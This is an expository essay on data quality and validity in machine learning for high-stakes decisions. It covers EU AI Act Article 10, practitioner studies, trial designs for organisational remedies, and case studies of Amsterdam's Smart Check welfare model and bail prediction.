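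Companies therefore do value data work when it visibly improves a model's score. A language-model developer soon finds out whether new examples helped. But a nurse who records blood pressure more carefully may improve a model that another organisation trains two years later, and will never hear about it. Representative data can even lower a developer's score, since adding rural patients makes both the task and the test harder.

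Recent evidence from Europe supports this. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 practitioners about what motivated them to deal with data problems, and 68% chose the effect on model performance. This motive encourages people to fix faults that lower a test score, but it gives them no reason to look for a wrong label or a missing group.

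### What Article 10 requires

A law can make a company care about faults that its own tests miss. The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, classes software that scores exams, sorts job applications, decides on loans or assists in robotic surgery as high-risk. Article 10 sets the rules for these systems' data.

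The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, in view of the system's purpose. If our clinic's risk model counted as high-risk, the supplier would have several specific duties.

| Duty in Article 10 | What the supplier would have to consider |
|---|---|
| Take account of the setting where the system will be used | Half of the clinic's patients are rural |
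| State assumptions about what the data measure | Whether emergency admissions stand for serious illness |
| Identify gaps and how to address them | Patients without a blood pressure reading are missing |
| Examine possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs | A nurse's call may prevent an admission, so the next dataset will show that patient as low-risk |

This list is good because it covers choices made long before training, and a developer who followed it honestly would have to talk to the clinic. But it is also vague. The law doesn't specify how many rural patients are enough, and the supplier could avoid much of the difficulty by declaring that the model is meant for large city hospitals. Even that would help our clinic, because the clinic would then know the model wasn't meant for it.

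Technical standards should eventually supply the detail, and a company that follows them will be presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

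The delay has postponed Article 10 itself, which was due to apply from August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The law that made the change, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says that late standards and late preparations by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text replaced a mechanism that would have tied the delay to readiness with fixed dates. Companies may therefore have to comply in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished.

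Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the changes are more cosmetic than real and have only provided more time. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, but someone who thinks they are too lenient could make the same complaint about the delay.

The amended Act does remove one practical obstacle. Developers need data on ethnicity to measure a model's errors for each ethnic group, but European law restricts the use of such data. The original Act made an exception for companies that develop high-risk systems and need to check them for bias. The amended Act extends it to organisations that use these systems and to developers and users of other AI. Our clinic could therefore use data on its own patients' ethnicity to check a model for bias, though only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

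The amendment also lets the Commission limit duties under the Act for certain products if existing product law protects people equally well. It is therefore not yet certain how much of Article 10 will apply directly to medical devices.

In the United States, by contrast, most AI devices reach the market after the company shows the FDA that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new device could match an older one and share its unrepresentative data. Public summaries have started to include more information about the patients in device studies, as the audits described earlier found, but a company can disclose more without collecting better data.

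### Companies preparing for the rules

Article 10 doesn't apply yet, so nobody can measure its effect on models. But European companies have had to follow the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, since 2018, and many are preparing for the AI Act. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* is based on interviews that University of Amsterdam researchers held with 14 practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data or models in fields such as banking, health and transport, and four had legal or compliance roles in auditing. The researchers also asked participants how their teams would respond to three hypothetical situations: a model that performs badly for some groups, a promising dataset of unclear origin and an approaching audit.

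Most of these people said that audits, legal duties and fear of fines drove their work on data quality, and one thought a large fine could bankrupt the company. But this pressure did not ensure that they knew what was in their data. Several teams reconstructed its lineage, the record of where data came from and how it changed, only after something had failed or a regulator had asked for evidence. A data scientist at a bank joked that tracing one dataset from source to model would mean going through five teams and seven tools.

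The staff who first process data often don't know which fields matter to the model, and those who build the model don't know who has checked what. Technical and legal staff had the same problem. One data analyst recalled that the technical team had expected the legal team to review certain procedures, while the legal team thought the technical team was handling them. Both teams wanted to be involved earlier.

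Lawyers and engineers also used the same words differently. To a lawyer, accurate data means that each person's record is correct, while engineers tend to look at statistical patterns across the dataset. Every record from the city hospital could be correct and the dataset could still be unsuitable for our clinic.

Some of the companies used datasheets, but staff usually wrote them afterwards, and the datasheets soon went out of date. The data scientist at the bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page report explaining the team's technical work in plain language. Even so, many participants said they would struggle to produce everything an auditor might want. One engineer could show what the team had tested last month, but not what had happened at every step.

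In the invented situations, several participants would refuse to use the dataset of unclear origin until somebody had established its source. Others admitted that deadlines sometimes override the rules, and one might try the data in an experiment to see whether it helped. When a model did badly for some groups, teams wanted to fix it, but the business wanted to keep it running. One data scientist described this as "a negotiation rather than a quality decision". Once they had legal approval, some teams also felt free to do as they liked until the next major review, although even one new feature can change which legal duties apply.

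This is a small study, and the researchers found participants through their own contacts and at industry events. Most participants worked for large companies, and all had some experience of compliance. The researchers relied on what participants said about their work because they couldn't observe it. But people rarely exaggerate their own failure to follow rules, so the admissions are fairly credible.

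A survey by Wang and colleagues, from the same research team, shows how common some of these problems are. It covered practitioners in 24 EU countries, most of them recruited in November 2024. Lack of documentation was a problem for 41%, second only to missing values at 43%. The most common activity was filling in missing values (66%), while 50% checked that the data were accurate.

Practitioners who worked with legal teams were aware of 3.81 aspects of data protection law on average, against 1.94 for those who didn't. They also felt responsible for more of them, 2.40 against 1.26. Companies should probably have lawyers and engineers work together, but these differences may come from the industry, since regulated industries are more likely to have both legal teams and well-informed engineers. Knowing more about the law also doesn't necessarily lead to better data.

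Another survey result shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Practitioners whose teams worked on fair representation of different groups were more likely to report biased data as a problem, with a correlation of 0.58. Wang and colleagues suggest that teams take up this work where bias is more severe or easier to see, which is a better explanation than the work making the data worse. The same caution applies when a remedy is correlated with good results.

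### Involving experts and field staff

Domain experts can find faults that developers would not notice, as the patrollers did when they pointed out the missing poaching attacks. Companies seem to have learned from such cases. Deng and colleagues found a growing number of studies in which developers work with outside experts, such as clinicians who judge whether a medical system is safe and relevant. In one study, health-care experts worried that pressure for speed and profit conflicted with patient care.

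Deng and colleagues report that the people who will use a system usually become involved late, once its main features are settled, and often only through intermediaries such as user researchers. By then, someone has chosen the outcome to predict and the records to use. A nurse who sees the finished risk model can say that it picks the wrong patients, but the supplier may need a new label and another year of data to fix it.

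Experts also need some power over the project. The review mentions unequal power, poor communication and weak incentives as reasons collaboration fails. Asking a nurse for an opinion costs little and may change nothing. Paying for half a day of the nurse's time each week and requiring the nurse's agreement before anyone finalises the label would cost more, but the supplier would find the nurse's knowledge much harder to ignore.

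The Indian health researcher and the Korean data manager both saw the work improve after they told field partners or annotators more about the data, but neither case had a comparison group.

Experts can't replace technical checks, because they share their institution's blind spots. If everyone on a ward missed certain sepsis cases, a doctor there can't identify them, but an independent examination of a random sample of patients can reveal them. It is also unclear how often experts improve a model. The studies in this field mostly record that teams consulted an expert and what obstacles they met, which doesn't show whether the finished model was better than it would have been without the expert.

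### When a remedy becomes paperwork

Each of these remedies can turn into paperwork that people produce for an inspector and never use to make a decision. This risk is serious because it has already happened. Deng and colleagues describe studies of finance, human resources and health care in which organisations formally required fairness tests but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to carry them out. Practitioners in other studies feared that documentation would become a compliance exercise.

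Garfinkel's account of the Los Angeles clinic, whose staff kept files to justify their treatment of patients, helps to explain why. A datasheet is also an institutional record, and staff who know that a regulator or a customer's lawyer may read it have good reasons to describe the collection process carefully and leave out problems, such as a week when the sensor was broken. Stricter penalties for bad data could make this worse by giving staff more reason to hide problems.

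Automation will make documentation easier to produce. *CroissantMiner* extracts documentation into a standard machine-readable format, and *MetaGAI* tests how well AI models write model and data cards. Once software can fill in every section in a few minutes, a complete card will no longer be evidence that anyone thought about the data.

Automation could also remove some of the tedious work. Wang and colleagues recommend that software record each change to the data as it happens, so that nobody has to reconstruct it a year later. They also suggest blocking a model's release when its data fail an agreed check. Staff could then spend their time on questions they can answer only by asking someone.

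A company can easily check whether its datasheets affect decisions by counting how many datasets it rejected or changed last year because of something in a datasheet. If the answer is none, either all the data were good or nobody was using the datasheets.

### A trial that could show an effect

Hospitals have already randomly assigned patients to sepsis alerts and women to AI-supported breast screening. Researchers could also test organisational remedies in randomised trials, although this would take more effort than doing more interviews.

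The easiest experiment would plant faults in a dataset. Researchers could give 80 developers the same medical records, in which the label is cost of care and all the healthy patients are children. Half of the developers would also get a datasheet. Each developer would decide whether the data were fit for predicting illness in adults, and explain why. If 30% noticed a given fault without the datasheet and 60% noticed it with one, an experiment of this size would detect the difference about 80% of the time. It would measure the datasheet's effect on decisions directly, and take weeks instead of years.

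To test whether organisational remedies benefit patients, a national health service could randomly assign clinics that want a risk model to four groups. One group would get a datasheet that the supplier fills in during data collection. Another would get a paid nurse or doctor with a say over the outcome, the records and the labels. A third would get both, and the last would get neither. Clinics with cheaper arrangements would get the difference in cash for their projects, because otherwise the trial might only show that more money helps.

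The outcome should be the share of seriously ill patients whom each clinic identifies in time, with independent doctors examining a random sample of patients to establish who was ill. Accuracy on the supplier's test set is unsuitable because a better choice of data may lower it. Some clinics will abandon their model after an expert explains what is wrong with the data, and the analysis has to include them because comparing only finished models would introduce selection bias. A clinic that drops a bad model and returns to its old method may serve its patients better than one that keeps the model.

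The number of clinics needed on each side of a comparison is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²,

where d is the improvement to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome between clinics. The two constants set the chance of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of detecting a real effect at 80%. If σ is ten percentage points, detecting an improvement of ten points takes 16 clinics on each side, and detecting five points takes 63. The four-group design uses every clinic in both comparisons, so about 126 clinics could test the datasheet and the expert together, provided that the effect of one doesn't depend much on the other.

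A startup could not come close to affording that, but a large health service that already buys such models easily could. If the clinics that received only cash did as well as the others, the health service could give its projects bigger budgets instead of requiring datasheets and appointing experts.

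## How can a team tell whether machine learning suits a task?

Datasheets and expert advice help a team choose better data for a model it has already decided to build. Before deciding, the team can ask whether any model could do the job. Our clinic might find that nobody records what it needs to know, or that its nurses couldn't do anything useful with a prediction. It might learn this in a few weeks. Amsterdam worked for about four years on a model that screened welfare applications, and by its own estimate spent more than half a million euros, before abandoning it.

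### Tasks that no model can do

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, think people should establish that an AI system works before arguing about whether it is fair or transparent, though people often do the reverse. A buyer can weigh a product's drawbacks against its benefits only if the product works.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* draws on 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a system described as AI or data-driven failed and did harm. Some were engineering failures. Idaho, for example, used historical records to work out a formula for disabled people's support, but had to throw out two thirds of the records because of entry errors and figures that made no sense. A more careful team might have rescued the project.

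Other projects could not have succeeded. Raji and colleagues call a task conceptually impossible when nothing plausibly connects the data to the outcome, as when researchers try to detect criminality from a photograph of a face. A task is practically impossible when a connection may exist but the necessary data do not. Their main example is predictive policing. Victims don't report every crime, and the police record more crime where they patrol more, so there is no accurate record of when and where crimes occur. Raji and colleagues argue that there never will be.

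That claim is too strong for crime in general, because the police hear about nearly every murder but much less about fraud or domestic violence. Raji and colleagues say that a task can be impossible for one set of developers and possible for another, depending on earlier decisions about policy and data. A team therefore has to check whether its own records capture the outcome it wants to predict. A more powerful model won't make up for unreported burglaries, because they aren't in the data it learns from.

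The 283 cases come from a list that journalists and others compiled, so they are failures that attracted attention. They show many ways a system can fail, but not how often systems fail.

### Measuring what matters

Many of the things institutions want to predict can't be observed directly. Social scientists call these constructs, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that much of the harm from unfair systems comes from confusing a construct with its measurement. For instance, the makers of COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use, define reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Some school districts measure teacher quality by changes in pupils' test scores.

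In the notation used earlier, with y* for the outcome of interest and y for the recorded label, a simple model of measurement is

y = y* + e,

where e is the error. If the errors average zero in every group, they cancel out in a large dataset. If they don't, more data won't help. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of height on dating websites, where men and women both exaggerate but men exaggerate more. A million profiles would give a very precise and wrong estimate of the difference between the sexes.

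A measure can also be inaccurate even when all the data behind it is correct. Britain's Universal Credit system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account within a rolling month. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in one month, and so get less benefit.

There are several ways to test a measure's construct validity, or how well it captures its construct. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) adapts them to prediction. Our clinic could ask doctors whether emergency admissions cover everything they mean by serious illness (content validity). The doctors would point out that admissions miss patients who die at home. The clinic could compare admissions with a doctor's rating of the same patients (convergent validity),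 and check that admissions don't simply reflect how close people live to the hospital (discriminant validity). It could also check whether admitted patients are more likely to die in the following years (predictive validity).

None of these tests is conclusive, and the second measure may share the fault of the first. A doctor can rate only patients who come in, so the rating and the admissions could both miss people who stay away. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps an American county decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. Its developers trained it to predict whether a child would enter foster care, then showed that children with high scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries, which hospitals record independently of the welfare agency. That is good evidence that the score is related to harm, but it doesn't rule out that the score also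 reflects poverty.

A stable answer can still be invalid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which studies language models that grade other models' work, links random errors to poor reliability and systematic errors to poor validity. If a language model labels the same record identically a hundred times, the team learns only that the model is reliable.

Coston and colleagues put validity before fairness, since it is hard to judge whether a model is fair if it doesn't predict what it is supposed to. They cite a study of street stops in New York in which a model's error rates were equal among the people police had stopped but unequal across all residents. They also dislike checklists of steps to complete before release, because these are written as if the model will be released.

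Their own proposal begins with a description of the decision and its purpose. To test construct validity, the team then writes down the question it would ask an oracle, someone who knew the future, and compares that question with the recorded outcomes. Our clinic would ask which patients will fall seriously ill next year unless a nurse rings them. It can't answer this exactly from its records, partly because they don't show what a call would have changed.

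Official guidance partly addresses this question. Since 2019, Canada has required government agencies to assess the impact of the algorithms they use, and a thorough assessment should reveal any that are invalid. Britain's Data Ethics Framework includes questions about users' needs and selection bias, but according to Coston and colleagues it doesn't cover proxy outcomes. Their protocol would, although it is still a sketch that practitioners need to try out.

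### The argument against predicting individuals

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) go further than asking for better checks and criticise systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future, then use that prediction to make a decision about them. They found 47 possible examples in 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight important ones in detail, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool, software that ranks job applicants, and the algorithm that used cost of care as a measure of medical need.

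*Against Predictive Optimization* examines systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them, and looks for seven flaws in each. Three are familiar: the label differs from the real goal, the training data differ from the population of use, and a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. The other four are that social outcomes are hard to predict, that a technical adjustment can't remove unfairness between groups, that people can't effectively challenge the decisions, and that people change their behaviour to get a better score. The paper reports concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in every system, and concludes that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise.

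The evidence behind the 56 findings varies. Partial evidence can mean research on a similar product or the researchers' own reasoning, and the researchers rely on it more often for companies that disclose little. Showing that a flaw is present also doesn't show how much damage it does.

One of their examples, Epic's first sepsis model, is now weaker evidence of limits to prediction. The later version did much better, so the first model's weakness came largely from how Epic had built it. The evidence is stronger for crime. A simple model with two features predicted about as well as COMPAS, which had 137 available, so collecting more data of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

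### Seven questions

These four works together suggest a set of questions that a team can ask in order.

| Question | Answer that should stop the project | Answer that calls for a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone observe the outcome? | No, not even with a careful investigation | Yes, but slowly or at some cost |
| For whom does the institution record it? | Only for people staff picked, and nobody can check the others | Only for people staff picked, but the team can check a random sample of the others |
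| Does the record measure what matters? | The error probably differs between groups, and there is no second measure | A second, independent measure mostly agrees |
| Can the team collect data where it will use the model, and keep them current? | No | Yes, but it has only a small sample so far |
| Will anyone learn of the errors? | The decisions hide them | Staff will follow up a random share of cases, whatever the model predicts |
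| Does a prediction lead to a useful action? | Nobody can say what staff would do differently | The action works in general, but nobody has tested it on the people the model picks |
| Is there a better alternative? | A simple rule or a change to the service works as well | The model beats the alternatives on past cases |

The second and third questions often lead to different choices of measure. In Coston and colleagues' child welfare example, the agency knows for every family whether somebody reports it again, but a neighbour can report a family that has done nothing wrong. A child's removal from the home is a more serious sign of harm, but the agency records it only for families it has investigated. A team has to use the poor measure for everyone, use the better measure for a selected group, or pay to examine some of the families the agency hasn't investigated.

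On the fourth question, even a huge dataset may not represent the places where a tool is used. The Public Safety Assessment, another tool for American courts, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts there detain too many people. A local sample would have revealed the difference.

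A decision can prevent anyone from finding out that it was wrong. If a court jails a defendant who would have come back for trial, nobody will see the mistake. Appeals can reveal some errors if people know about the decision and have the means to challenge it. In 2015, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in 58,459 English tests that visa applicants had taken in Britain, and classified 58% as invalid. The Home Office couldn't check the results but began cancelling visas. Of 12,500 people who appealed, 3,600 won, though only some did so by showing that they hadn't cheated. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%, and an institution that can't narrow such a range shouldn't act on the output.

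The question about useful action has caused the most debate. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many policy problems need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, not what causes rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no such problem in public policy. A student may be likely to drop out because of bad marks or because the family is moving, and extra tutoring helps only in the first case.

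Kleinberg and colleagues' example was hip and knee replacement, which does little good if the patient dies within the year. They estimated that reassigning the riskiest 10% of operations to other patients would avoid 10,512 futile ones. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, or nearly four for each futile operation avoided. Other patients would get those operations, which makes the delays a less serious objection than Wang and colleagues consider them. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much each patient would benefit, which the model doesn't predict.

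Past treatment can also make a prediction dangerous to act on. One hospital model predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma. These patients did better because doctors had sent them to intensive care, so using the model to decide who could do without intensive care would have harmed them.

As alternatives to machine learning, Wang and colleagues suggest simple formulas that staff can calculate by hand, lotteries among qualified applicants, and broad categories such as the age groups that American states used for COVID-19 vaccines. An algorithm might have ranked people more precisely by their risk of death, but the public could understand the age groups, plan around them and argue about them. A team short of time could start with the questions about actions and alternatives, because it can answer them before it has any data.

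The table is meant for high-stakes uses. A travel agency can simply try a model that predicts who wants a holiday, because a wrong prediction only wastes an advertisement. Wang and colleagues would demand more justification when a system imposes a burden, when the consequences are severe, and when people can't go elsewhere. All three conditions apply to welfare investigations.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

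When Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, Dutch authorities already had a poor record with such systems. The national government's child care benefits algorithm had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* reports that an algorithm in Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients partly by their clothing and their fluency in Dutch.

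Amsterdam wanted to do better, and it let outsiders examine the result. Lighthouse Reports, a journalism group, investigated the case with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The group's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story through the people involved.

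A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The Smart Check model was meant to replace the first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors more often. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

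The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether it had been "investigation worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people on welfare.

The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input contributes to the score. The city sent any application with a score above 0.56 for further investigation.

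They also consulted widely. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents welfare recipients, did not. The city dropped age and several other variables in response to the council's comments, but in March 2022 the council asked it to end the experiment, saying that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the algorithm was disproportionate. Such distrust may be hard to overcome. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions only slightly.

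The city then ran the model on applications from the previous year, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports' figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show why a city's definition of fairness matters.

| Measure for the first model | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
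|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. But that measure is the product of two others:

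share of all applicants wrongly flagged = share with nothing to investigate × share of those people wrongly flagged.

The figures imply that 40.3% of non-Dutch and 53.0% of Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the city had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 37% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 28% of the Dutch ones. As long as the share of people who need investigating differs between the groups, the city can't equalise both measures unless it stops flagging anyone wrongly. The difference between the groups is itself uncertain, since it depends on the judgement of the staff who labelled the cases.

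### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. This differs from importance weighting, which makes a dataset resemble the population the model will be used on. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled investigation worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label. Giving the 40 a weight of 1.25 and the 60 a weight of 0.83 makes each group count as about 50. The remaining 60 Western and 40 non-Western applicants get weights of 0.83 and 1.25, so they also count as about 50 each. The model is then less likely to treat an input as suspicious just because it is more common among migrants. But the weights are based on the nationality gap in past investigations, and that gap may be different among new applicants.

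The model seemed to work in tests. Western and non-Western applicants were now wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, and the city measured a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. In the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city told the public that the model selected cases better than staff did and treated nearly all groups more equally. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, had grown.

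In 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers would have, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also changed direction. Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men, whereas the first model had wrongly flagged men more often.

Accounts of the pilot disagree about its dates and the caseworkers' role. The city's register dates it from April to July, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with how caseworkers had performed on other applications.

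One fairly clear cause of the excess flags is that the threshold was too low for real applicants, as Lighthouse Reports concludes, though it would have been easy to raise. Suppose a model flags 70% of the applications that need investigating and 25% of the rest. If half of the applications in a dataset need investigating, 26% of the flags are wrong. If only 7% do, 83% of the flags are wrong, and the model flags 281 people in every 1,000. The pilot's results were better than those in this example.

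The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the people who checked the flagged cases may have judged them differently this time. Chance could also explain some of it. If the model had wrongly flagged 240 people, from equal numbers of male and female applicants, a 22% gap would mean about 132 women and 108 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eight.

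The project manager wanted about another year of testing, because the city couldn't rule out that the model was discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city went back to relying on caseworkers. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with such a biased algorithm.

The city had to run Lighthouse Reports' tests itself because data protection law prevented it from releasing individual records. It couldn't reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets, and some figures differ from those it had published. But the results mostly agree with the city's internal reports, and a city that wanted to hide something probably wouldn't have handed over several versions of its model.

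### The questions applied

The second question would have been a problem for Smart Check. A thorough investigation shows whether an application is wrong, but the city had recorded that outcome only for people whom staff had chosen to investigate. Before training a model, the city could have investigated a random sample of applications to estimate how many needed attention. That would have given the developers a better basis for choosing a threshold.

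The label was also doubtful. "Investigation worthy" describes an official's opinion of an application, so Wang and colleagues would probably say that Smart Check automates past judgement rather than predicting a future event. Such a model applies the staff's habits more consistently than the staff do, but copies their mistakes. The label can also cover both a missing document and deliberate fraud, which call for different responses.

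The city did better on the remaining questions. It collected data from current applicants, had staff check the flags, and tested the model before relying on it. Misses were harder to spot, because an application the model passed got a closer look only if another employee noticed something. The city's weakest answer was on alternatives. A council member thought the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person, and Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, suggested an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who don't apply.

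So, given the answers in 2019, the city needed to run a small pilot based on a random sample, but didn't need to abandon the idea. The Participation Council's objection included useful statistical advice as well as a moral complaint. If only 3% of applications are fraudulent, a model whose training cases are more than half positive will need careful adjustment.

The answers are much better for breast screening. It has a defined population and reliable ways to find out who has cancer. Doctors also know what to do with a positive result, and the Swedish trial compared AI support directly with the existing alternative. The main doubt is about the third question, because finding a particular cancer early may not help the woman who has it.

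### When people decide instead

If a team rejects a model, people still have to make the decision, and they often rely on the same faulty records. In Amsterdam's tests, caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

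The best-known evidence that a model could improve on human judgement comes from bail decisions. Kleinberg and other researchers trained a model to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial. They had outcomes only for defendants whom judges had released, so they relied on courts assigning cases more or less at random to lenient and strict judges. As in the contraction method described earlier, they could then use the model to select whom to jail from among the people a lenient judge had released.

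In their simulations, following the model cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more crime. Suppose judges jail 200 of every 1,000 defendants and 120 of those released commit a crime. In the best case, following the model would reduce the number who commit a crime to about 90, or the number jailed to about 116. Judges may care about more than total crime, such as violent crime or racial inequality, so the researchers checked these too. Every category of crime fell, and the model could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

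The finding about jailing different people is more secure than the finding about jailing far fewer. It relies only on known outcomes, because the model chooses whom to jail from among people a lenient judge released. Jailing far fewer people means releasing some whom even lenient judges kept in jail, and nobody knows what they would have done. The researchers have to assume that these people would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records, but a judge may have had a good reason to jail them, such as something noticed in court that isn't in the file.

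Both results also depend on recorded crime, which misses offences that the police never discover. Both come from simulations in which the model decides, whereas judges in a real court would overrule it. This could help if they have information the model lacks, or cancel the benefit if they don't. To find out, a court would have to compare misconduct among defendants released by the judges with misconduct among those released by the model, with both releasing the same share. Otherwise a judge who jails more people will look more accurate because fewer defendants are free to offend.

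Wang and colleagues object that predicting risk distracts courts from better actions, since reminders alone reduce the number of people who miss their hearings. That is a good reason to try reminders first. But courts that send reminders still have to decide whom to release, and the bail study suggests many of their current decisions are poor.

Some objections to models apply equally to people. If two groups differ in how many members need investigating, caseworkers can't equalise every measure of fairness either. Caseworkers may not explain their decisions any better, although an applicant can at least argue with them. However, a model repeats a mistake for everyone who resembles the first victim, while the mistakes of many caseworkers partly cancel out. But the city can measure and change a model's errors much more easily, as it did before the pilot.

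Wang and colleagues are right that developers should have to justify a new system that can lead to people being jailed or having their finances searched. But the fair comparison is with what the institution does now. Amsterdam could draw applications at random and have independent experts examine each one without knowing what the caseworker or the model had decided, then count how often the caseworkers and the model each flagged someone wrongly or missed fraud. A thousand applications would probably be enough to compare wrongful flags, but only about 30 of them would involve fraud, so the city would need several thousand to find out which process misses more.
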